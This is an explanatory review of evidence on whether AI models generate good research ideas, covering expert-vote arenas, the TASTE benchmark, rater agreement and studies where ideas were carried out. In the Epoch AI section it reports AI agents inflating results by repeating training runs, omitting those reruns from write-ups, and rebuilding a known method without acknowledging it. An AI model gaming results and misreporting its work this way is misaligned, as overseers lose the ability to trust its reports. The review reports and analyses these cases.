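Two equally strong systems each win half the time. If system A beats system B in three votes out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and the formula gives A a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C just as often, A's lead over C is about 2.2. The model then predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared them. This is useful when there are 276 possible pairs of systems and a limited number of experts.

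Real votes never fit such a pattern exactly, so Chen and colleagues compute the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. They count a tie, or a verdict that both ideas are bad, as half a win for each side. They then convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, on which a lead of about 190 points corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. They estimate the uncertainty by redrawing the votes at random 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings.

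These are some of the ratings for overall quality:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,294 |
| AI-Researcher (agent) with DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,277 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1,221 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1,221 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,070 |
| AI-Researcher with GPT-4o | 972 |
| ResearchAgent (agent) with DeepSeek V3.2 | 911 |
| GPT-4o | 830 |
| MOOSE-Chem (agent) with GPT-4o | 675 |

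GPT-5.1 leads DeepSeek V3.2 by 194 points, which means that experts would prefer its proposal about three times in four.

Putting a model inside an agent helped much less reliably than using a better model. AI-Researcher, which generates several directions and picks one to develop, raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 177 points, but the other four agent designs all lowered it. ResearchAgent scored 189 points lower than the model alone, despite using eight times as much text per proposal. However, to keep the material equal, Chen and colleagues had removed the agents' literature searches and outside databases, which some of the designs depend on, so the complete agents might do better.

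The experts preferred detailed proposals. Ratings for overall quality correlated especially closely with ratings for specificity, and the top systems wrote out formulas, algorithms and experiments, while the weakest produced something like an abstract. When two systems had similar ratings, experts chose the longer proposal 56% of the time, so a system can raise its rating somewhat by writing more. Adjusting for length changes the ranking somewhat, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with the old.

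Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 57% of the time, but the ranking was much more stable than individual votes. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it from random halves of the panel, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.98.

In small trials in biology and physics, with four experts each, four of the systems ranked in the same order as in computer science. The top two systems' biology ratings overlap within their margins of error, so this is only early evidence that the ranking holds in other fields.

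The arena included no human ideas, so the ratings show how far GPT-5.1 is ahead of GPT-4o but not how a good researcher would compare. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### AI proposals next to papers from 2026

*IdeaTaste* compared proposals by AI models released in 2026 with papers that researchers published that year. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of each kind, without being told the source. Each document received two reviews. The documents covered four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves).

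Six models wrote the proposals, sixteen from each. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon came out in 2026, while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025. Averaged over all six, the proposals scored below the papers on every measure of quality. Separating the models by year gives a different picture, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Criterion | Papers from 2026 | Four models of 2026 | Two models of 2025 |
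|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 50 | 45 | 26 |
| Presentation | 63 | 65 | 44 |
| Contribution | 54 | 53 | 30 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 65 | 62 |
| Expected success | 71 | 54 | 43 |
| Overall rating | 49 | 42 | 31 |

Reviewers rated the newer models' proposals about as high as the papers on presentation and contribution, but about 11 points lower on feasibility and 17 points lower on expected success.

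In the 2024 comparison, AI ideas scored slightly higher than human ones on expected effectiveness. Models have improved since then, so the reversal in *IdeaTaste* probably comes from its design. *IdeaTaste* used published papers instead of ideas written on request, and it didn't select the best AI proposals. This makes it a harder test for AI and a closer measure of whether AI can match what researchers actually pursue, but it gives the human ideas the benefit of hindsight.

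The reviewers could also often tell the AI proposals from the papers, labelling 86% of the proposals as machine-made but only 39% of the papers. A reviewer with a low opinion of AI could have marked the proposals down, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how often this happened.

Half of the proposals shared an idea with a 2026 paper, according to a model judge. The reviewers did not see the unmatched proposals as good directions that people had overlooked, and scored them 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for matched ones. Human papers without an AI counterpart scored 72, so lacking a match did not lower their scores.

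The authors conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. This is plausible, but unmatched proposals and unmatched human papers aren't quite equivalent. A human paper without an AI counterpart may still resemble other human papers, while an unmatched proposal is further from the field's current work and possibly from what its reviewers know. The larger survey found that scientists think an idea is less likely to be true when it is less like their own, so reviewers might also underrate truly original ideas.

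The sample is small for judging any one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but sixteen proposals are too few to rule out luck. None of the four newer models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the results may understate what AI could do by then.

### Three questions with different evidence

An expert can be asked whether an idea is interesting, whether it is better than a human idea, or which of two models had the better one. The evidence on these questions is of very different ages:

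| Question | Later panels that asked it | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Does the idea interest an expert? | *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*; Gu and Krenn | GPT-5.2, from late 2025, with six judges |
| Does it beat a human idea? | Gu and Krenn, in the small test; *IdeaTaste* | Four models of 2026, with eleven judges |
| Which model has better ideas? | Chen and colleagues | Models from late 2025 |

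The only real evidence on 2026 models is about how their ideas compare with human ideas, and it comes from one computer science panel. That panel also scored the four newer models separately, but on too few proposals to rank them.

Nearly 5,500 people gave usable ratings or votes across the four panels, but only 17 of them assessed human ideas alongside AI ideas. Most of these ratings and votes therefore can't show whether AI has better ideas than researchers.

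An answer to one question is also weak evidence about the others. GPT-5.1 could win most of its comparisons with other models and still produce ideas that bore most group leaders. A proposal can interest a group leader and still be worse than what the leader's own students would suggest if given more time. One easy improvement would be to enter human proposals in an arena as another competitor. The Bradley–Terry calculation would then place researchers on the same scale as the models, and each new model would be compared with them too.

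## How far experts agree, and how agreement can be raised

Experts who judge research ideas often disagree. In the 2024 study, one half of an idea's judges agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found 57% agreement between two experts on overall quality. A ranking of systems can still be reliable, because thousands of votes average out much of the noise. But a benchmark that asks a model to pick the better of two proposals needs a right answer for every pair, and often the only answer available is one expert's opinion.

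### The human standard

The earlier example, in which two experts were each right 80% of the time and agreed on 68% of pairs, follows from a general formula. If each expert is right with probability *a* and their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement is

*p* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For experts who do better than chance, this gives

*a* = (1 + √(2*p* − 1)) / 2

Against one expert's labels, a flawless model would score *a*, and a model exactly as good as the experts would score *p*.

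| Agreement between experts (*p*) | Score of a flawless model (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

If experts agree 53% of the time, a flawless model would score only 12 points above random guessing. On a test of about 90 pairs, chance can move a score by ten points either way, so the test could barely distinguish a flawless model from random guessing. With 77% agreement, the gap grows to 37 points.

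The 77% is the score that another expert would get. Models can exceed human scores like this one, though people often treat them as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two inconsistent annotators and trained a simple model on their labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the annotators matched each other at 0.58 and the model matched them at 0.67. The model had learned what the annotators had in common, without their random errors.

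High agreement doesn't prove that experts are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy from how often they agree, assuming that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. By the same reasoning, two equally accurate experts who agree 77% of the time can each be right at most √0.77, or about 88%, of the time. Their agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because experts who share a mistaken belief can agree and both be wrong.

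### How TASTE turns human proposals into machine ones

Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark through the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and published it in August 2026. They started with 93 project proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for fellows.

Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have led to it. One question concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. In it, an imagined researcher complains that defences score well on benchmarks but fail in real use against new kinds of attack that the benchmarks don't contain. He or she suspects that the scores reflect "something other than real-world robustness" and asks what research would help.

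This question states a problem without hinting at a solution. Mentioning attackers who adapt to each defence, for example, would have supplied part of an idea. The authors discarded questions that were too vague, missed the original proposal's real motivation or revealed its key insight. They also wrote some questions themselves, and kept 45 in all.

Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals per question and, acting as a grader, kept the best of every four. The authors had a model rate how closely each remaining proposal resembled one of the human proposals, and used this as a rough measure of quality. With some human feedback, an agent picked three proposals per question, aiming for quality and variety. After a final round of rewriting, there were 135 proposals. The authors judged that selecting for resemblance to human work made the proposals better but less novel.

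Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the results. Four of them scored each question's three proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea worthy of a research fellow and 5 one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores. Of the 1,071 scores from both rounds, nearly half were a 1 or a 2, and only 20 were a 5.

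### What discussion changed

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had discussed the same proposals separately:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

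The headline result is a rise in agreement from 53%, for all first impressions, to 68%, for revised opinions that the researcher held with strong confidence. Across all preferences, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. It improved only for the confident ones, so discussion alone did not produce the rise.

The comparison with the other pair matters because people who discuss something tend to agree more afterward, whether or not they are right. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had 42 experienced grant reviewers form four panels and score a shared pool of applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, agreement among a panel's assigned reviewers rose from 0.09 to 0.55, while agreement between panels fell from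 0.23 to 0.10. In one meeting, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4, on a scale where lower is better. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three promptly switched to 5.

Agreement within one panel therefore overstates how far experts agree independently. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that reviewers of proposals for the ALMA telescope ranked 63–71% of pairs the same way after panel discussion, but by then they had influenced one another, unlike the people behind the 68% agreement in TASTE.

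The rise from 59% to 68% among strongly confident preferences rests on about 60 to 70 comparisons at each stage, so its margin of error is larger than the rise itself. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first score with their partner's, without any discussion, and agreement stayed at 57%. This suggests that the discussion itself helped raise agreement, though this sample is also small.

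The transcripts show what a conversation can fix. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 summarise the recorded disagreements and sort 129 of them by main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |
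| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |

A ten-minute discussion can correct a misreading or alert an expert to a paper they had missed. It is less likely to resolve the two most common causes of disagreement, which account for 44% of cases. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and only did what the question asked. Both kept their rankings, although they understood each other's reasons.

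Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow specialities, but evidence from grant review gives some reason to doubt that this would raise agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Specialists may have firmer and more conflicting expectations about what will work. Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers wouldn't help much, since stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. More reviewers would help, but Hesselberg and colleagues calculate from earlier studies that a grant application would need between 6 and 15 to reach the usual standard of good reliability.

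### From 68% to 77%

The last rise in agreement came from keeping only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals written for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 pairs. Baig and colleagues therefore also compared proposals written for different questions. If a researcher gave one a 4 and another a 2, they counted that as a preference for the first.

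This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions.

For many of these pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the authors simulated one. Suppose a researcher gave proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 2, so the label favored P. For each proposal, the authors randomly drew one of the two scores given by the other pair of researchers who had discussed it. Draws of 3 for P and 2 for Q would confirm the label, 2 and 3 would contradict it, and equal scores would not count. On the 85 proposal pairs that gave a usable result, the draws confirmed the label 77% of the time.

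A more common method counts only pairs for which one other researcher scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement by this method, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. A single person applies the same standard to both proposals, but when a different person scores each one, a harsh reader of P and a lenient reader of Q can produce scores that reverse a preference they share. Baig and colleagues therefore think 77% is slightly too low.

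Other details suggest that the 77% figure may be too high. When the authors chose at random which pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four proposals that still appear ten times each, it is about 70%. The authors also tested their filters on the same ratings that produced the 77%, so part of the gain may be due to chance and not recur with a new panel. They had four of the researchers rate 24 more questions, based on existing papers instead of human proposals. Agreement on these was much lower, and the authors left those ratings out.

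Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels in TASTE, because the others rarely reported strong confidence together with a large gap in scores. A model that does well on TASTE has therefore mostly matched the taste of three people, although a wider group confirmed their choices.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. Each model received the researchers' scoring guide and predicted which of two proposals a given researcher had scored higher after discussion. They showed every pair in both orders, with and without the questions, and averaged the answers. Fable 5 was the most accurate at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least accurate at 41%.

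Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so nearly all of them are indistinguishable from chance. Even the top score is weak evidence by itself, because if 19 models guessed independently at random on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average.

Two further results make luck a less likely explanation for Fable 5's score. The score rose from 48% to 60% as the model reasoned for longer, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. The rest of the ranking is fragile. Claude Opus 5 went from 51% to 62% when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction.

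The models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question:

| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

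The scoring guide told both researchers and models to judge each proposal on its merits, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. The models still focused on the question. A model that classified their written reasons attributed 42% of their decisions on same-question pairs to the question, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of these five models an average of 17 points, or about three pairs out of 18.

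That gain took the models from well below chance, where they tended to prefer the proposals that researchers liked less, to roughly chance. Hiding the question therefore removed a bias, but the models still agreed with researchers only about as often as guessing would. Perhaps the proposal that follows a question most literally is often the duller one, as the researcher in the jailbreak discussion complained, but 18 pairs are too few to establish this. The same bias could affect any benchmark that shows a model judge an extracted question next to the ideas it prompted. The judge may reward ideas for following the question closely, even though the question is only a model's guess at what the original researcher had in mind.

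### Is the comparison with researchers fair?

TASTE selects clear cases, so its comparisons differ from the choices researchers usually face. Of its 50 proposals, 25 received a 1 or a 2 from the researcher who supplied the label, and only eight received a 4 or a 5. Many pairs therefore compare a passable proposal with a poor one, while a funder or laboratory has to choose among good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Some of that difference arises because top scores lie close to the funding line, where a small disagreement changes the decision.

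Without selection, however, there would have been almost nothing to measure, because the unfiltered labels agreed with other researchers about as often as coin tosses would. Selection also makes the models' failures more informative, since a model that can't recognise the better proposal when a researcher is confident and sees a large gap is unlikely to do well on closer calls. But a high score could be overinterpreted, because a future model that reaches 77% will have matched researchers only on the easier choices.

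The proposals also all come from Opus 4.6, so they share its habits. The model had already graded them and discarded those it rated weak, so the remaining differences in quality may be the ones that it, and perhaps other models trained in similar ways, are worst at detecting. That could make TASTE unusually hard for models. Testing them on a mix of proposals from people and several models would show whether this is the case.

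Neither the researchers nor the models worked under the best conditions. The schedule gave researchers about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it, far less time than Gupta and Pruthi's experts took to search for copied ideas. The models had no literature search, which they would need to notice that someone had already done a project. They also had no partner to correct their misreadings, whereas both the labels and the scores that confirmed them came from researchers who had discussed the proposals. The 77% is therefore a standard for researchers after discussion. Nobody has measured how well one researcher working alone would do on the same 92 pairs.

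Fable 5's 17-point deficit is partly due to a few repeated proposals. On the 52 pairs that remain without the four most frequent ones, it scores 62% against about 70% for researchers, and an eight-point gap on so few pairs could easily be chance. The evidence that most models tested were poor at this task is stronger than the evidence for any particular gap between the best model and a researcher.

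TASTE also does not measure every kind of research taste. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's fixed problems, where experimental results determine the score, so no panel has to agree. TASTE did not include that model, and choosing a problem may require different abilities from designing experiments for a problem someone else has chosen.

TASTE's proposals are all machine-made, so it can't show whether machines propose research as well as people do. Baig and colleagues compared longer machine proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers judging them had no discussion stage and agreed with one another only about half the time, so noise could have hidden almost any difference in quality.

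The authors also ran an informal blind trial in December 2025. They generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, chose the best two themselves, and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written the two proposals, which ranked 37th and last out of 74.

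## What happens when the ideas are carried out

The only way to check an expert's prediction about a proposal is to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 comparison, 24 generated by the AI system and 19 written by human experts. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before they were carried out, but slightly lower afterward.

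### Forty-three projects

Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, so that people couldn't pick the ideas they liked best. They weren't told whether a person or a machine had written the idea. They had three months to build the method, run the experiments and write a four-page paper, which took about 100 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know the source either, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project.

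The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and the reviewers earned $50 per review. At those rates the labour cost roughly $120,000, or nearly $3,000 per idea, which helps explain why most evaluations judge proposals without carrying them out.

The rules allowed changes to the experiments but not to the core method. One human idea, for example, was to make a model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, without retraining it. One copy of the model classifies each question by whether it involves the forbidden topic. The question then goes either to a copy that answers normally or to one that gives a useless reply, and a fourth copy checks the result. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the original model got 49.5% right, while the finished system got 24.6%, about the same as guessing. The score on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

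Some of that success was due to the researcher who built the system. The proposal suggested revising the instructions if the first results were poor. The researcher used software that automatically searches for better wording, and this alone lowered the score on the cybersecurity questions from 31.7% to 24.6%. An execution study therefore measures an idea together with the person who carried it out. Random assignment keeps this from systematically favouring one side, but with about twenty projects per side, chance differences in who got which idea can still affect the results.

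### The lead that disappeared

These are the average scores before and after the work, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Human ideas: before | after | AI ideas: before | after | Extra fall of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall quality | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

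The "effectiveness" score was a prediction before the ideas were carried out and a judgment of actual results afterwards. In the later scoring, 3 meant that the method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and 5 meant mixed results. The typical idea therefore did not clearly beat existing methods, whether a person or an AI had proposed it. On overall quality, both final averages correspond to a rejection at a major conference.

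The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria (p-values of 0.025 or less after correcting for multiple tests). But when each idea counts once, none of the differences between the two groups' final scores is significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59). When every review counts separately, which is a less cautious test, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. Si and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the final scores would differ, and concluded that they had too few projects to confirm it.

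On effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ideas before they were carried out and 0.66 points lower afterward, so their score fell by 1.83 points more. The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas then overtook them.

### How much of the fall is luck?

Part of any unusually high score is luck with the judges, so ideas that start high tend to fall when new people score them, even if nothing else has changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, matters here because the 24 executed AI ideas had started with higher scores than AI ideas in general.

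A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could explain. In the 2024 comparison, the ideas that the AI system chose itself averaged 5.47 for expected effectiveness. The executed ones averaged 6.00. If the whole excess was luck, a new panel that read the same proposals, with no experiments at all, would have given them about 5.47, which is a fall of 0.53. The executed human ideas had started below the human average (4.83 against 5.13), so they should have risen by 0.30. Together that makes 0.83 of the 1.83 points. The same steps for the other criteria give:

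| Criterion | Extra fall of AI ideas | Expected from luck, at most | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Overall quality | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

These are upper estimates, because they assume that the first scores contained no information about which ideas were better within the AI group or within the human group. Some of the 24 may also have been ideas that Si picked by hand. Those had higher averages to begin with, so luck would explain less.

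Even on these estimates, luck accounts for less than half of the extra fall in scores on every criterion, and for almost none of it on novelty. But the part that luck doesn't explain is less certain than the published differences. Based on the published p-values, it would still be statistically significant for novelty and excitement, but probably not for effectiveness and overall quality.

The researchers working on AI ideas had more papers than those working on human ideas (a median of 11, compared with 5) and knew their topics slightly better, but they worked fewer hours (94 on average, compared with 113). They may have put in less effort, or a method that plainly wasn't working may have left them less to do. Reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and judged the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the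 results.

Dropouts are harder to rule out as a source of bias. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One project ended because the idea was too vague to build without inventing the method, and the others ended for personal reasons. If people are more likely to quit and cite personal reasons when an idea is going badly, the finished projects make the weaker group of ideas look better than it was.

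### What the work changed and what it revealed

Si and colleagues counted about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas, nearly all to the experiments, but the kinds of change differed. The researchers who carried out the projects changed the datasets 18 times in the 24 AI projects and 11 times in the 19 human ones. They changed how success was measured 13 times in the AI projects and 5 times in the human ones. One AI proposal called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that does not exist. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", named two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed.

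In six projects based on AI ideas, and none based on human ideas, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" originally called for ratings from native speakers of many languages, which a judge in 2024 had singled out as a possible major contribution. The completed project used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had really improved. The judge's enthusiasm was therefore partly for an evaluation that was never carried out. These substitutions explain little of the overall result, however, because scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas even without those six projects.

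The repairs may even have helped the AI ideas. An unusable dataset makes a proposal worse, but a human researcher had fixed that problem before the reviewers saw the project.

Most of the fall seems to have happened because reviewers of the finished work could see the results. Judges of the proposals had often given credit on the assumption that the method would work, and some said so. One wrote that "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", an AI idea for reducing bias, would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all if they didn't. When carried out, "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic instruction to be empathetic. Reviewers of the finished work also complained of missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Judges of the proposals had rarely mentioned these faults, even though some were visible in the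 plans.

The drop in novelty scores is odd, because an idea doesn't become less original when its experiment fails. Reviewers could count papers up to December 2024 as earlier work, which might have lowered the scores, but the scores for human ideas barely changed under the same rule. Reviewers may rate everything about a project lower when its result is disappointing. That would fit the correlation of 0.81 between the drop in a project's overall score and its drop in novelty. The correlation would also fit if a working implementation made borrowed methods easier to recognise under their new names, as Gupta and Pruthi's findings might suggest.

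Scores given before the work was done were nearly unrelated to scores given afterward, which is the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to pick ideas by reading them. On overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The strongest correlation on any criterion was −0.32, for excitement about AI ideas. With so few projects, each of these figures has a margin of error of 0.4 or more, and scores from two to four judges who often disagree could hardly have predicted anything well. A moderate relationship could therefore exist without showing up here, but the study contains no evidence that the judges could tell which ideas would succeed.

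These results don't describe current systems, because the ideas came from the 2024 comparison. The ideas were also all about prompting, where it is easy to invent a trick that sounds clever. Nobody has repeated the experiment by having human researchers carry out ideas from a 2026 model. The newer evidence comes from studies in which the same agent generates the ideas and carries them out.

### Inventing a training method

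*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI judged their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

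Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the scope of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that the model had access to.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost the same training run and keeping the good outcomes. This raises the reported score even when the method is useless. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left out its reruns. An expert who judged these methods from the write-ups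 alone would have rated them too highly, so carrying out an idea shows little about how good it is unless somebody checks the work.

Some of the models' shortfall in Epoch AI's main experiment may have come from poor execution of ideas that could have worked, rather than from a lack of good ideas. Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They no longer needed to come up with the idea, but they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and gave up on it. Fable 5 didn't match the paper's result even when it had the text.

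The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded and left out the many ideas that other researchers tried and abandoned. A fairer human baseline would be a few good researchers with the same 3,000 hours of GPU time and no knowledge of SDPO, and some of them would probably fail too. Anthropic's agents had an easier comparison in this respect, because they were compared with two researchers working on the same problem.

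### Good hypotheses, abandoned early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert reviews rather than a single number. They took the questions behind two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. The agents had six days, GPUs for experiments and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

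The two papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, which surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Both reviewers also said that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. A panel that had read only those hypotheses might have rated the agents about as highly as the researchers. The agents went wrong when they tested the hypotheses. Each started with its most ambitious one, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, got a poor result and moved on to something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a handful of signals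 inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and found nearly all the same failures.

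The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answer to the same question, which could make any other answer look wrong to them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but consider the papers too poor for them to matter. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, for example, and would have been rejected without review.

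Unlike Epoch AI, the team found no significant attempt by the agents to make results look better than they were. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. This may be because they had to defend a paper, while Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, but the models and tasks also differed in many other ways.

### Nine hundred agents

More agents might produce more new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human-run laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The people provided topics, budgets and hardware, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on language models small enough that other agents could check the results by running the code.

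Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour is based on scores from two Gemini models, with no human experts involved. The models compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints, without seeing the authors' names, and scored the agents' work 2.0 points higher on experimental rigour and 0.4 points lower on novelty, on a ten-point scale. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a strict system for replicating results.

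A second comparison found a much wider gap in novelty. It covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

| Share of papers that … | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

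The human papers had all passed review at major conferences, which favour new methods that work, while the agents' studies had gone through no such filter. The agents also earned as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one, so they had less reason to look for a fix. Both differences widen the gap but probably don't account for all of it, because the agents typically diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

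The experiment also shows how much a reader can miss before anyone runs the code. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms marked as major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, but the text alone hadn't shown which ones would.

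### When a proof settles the question

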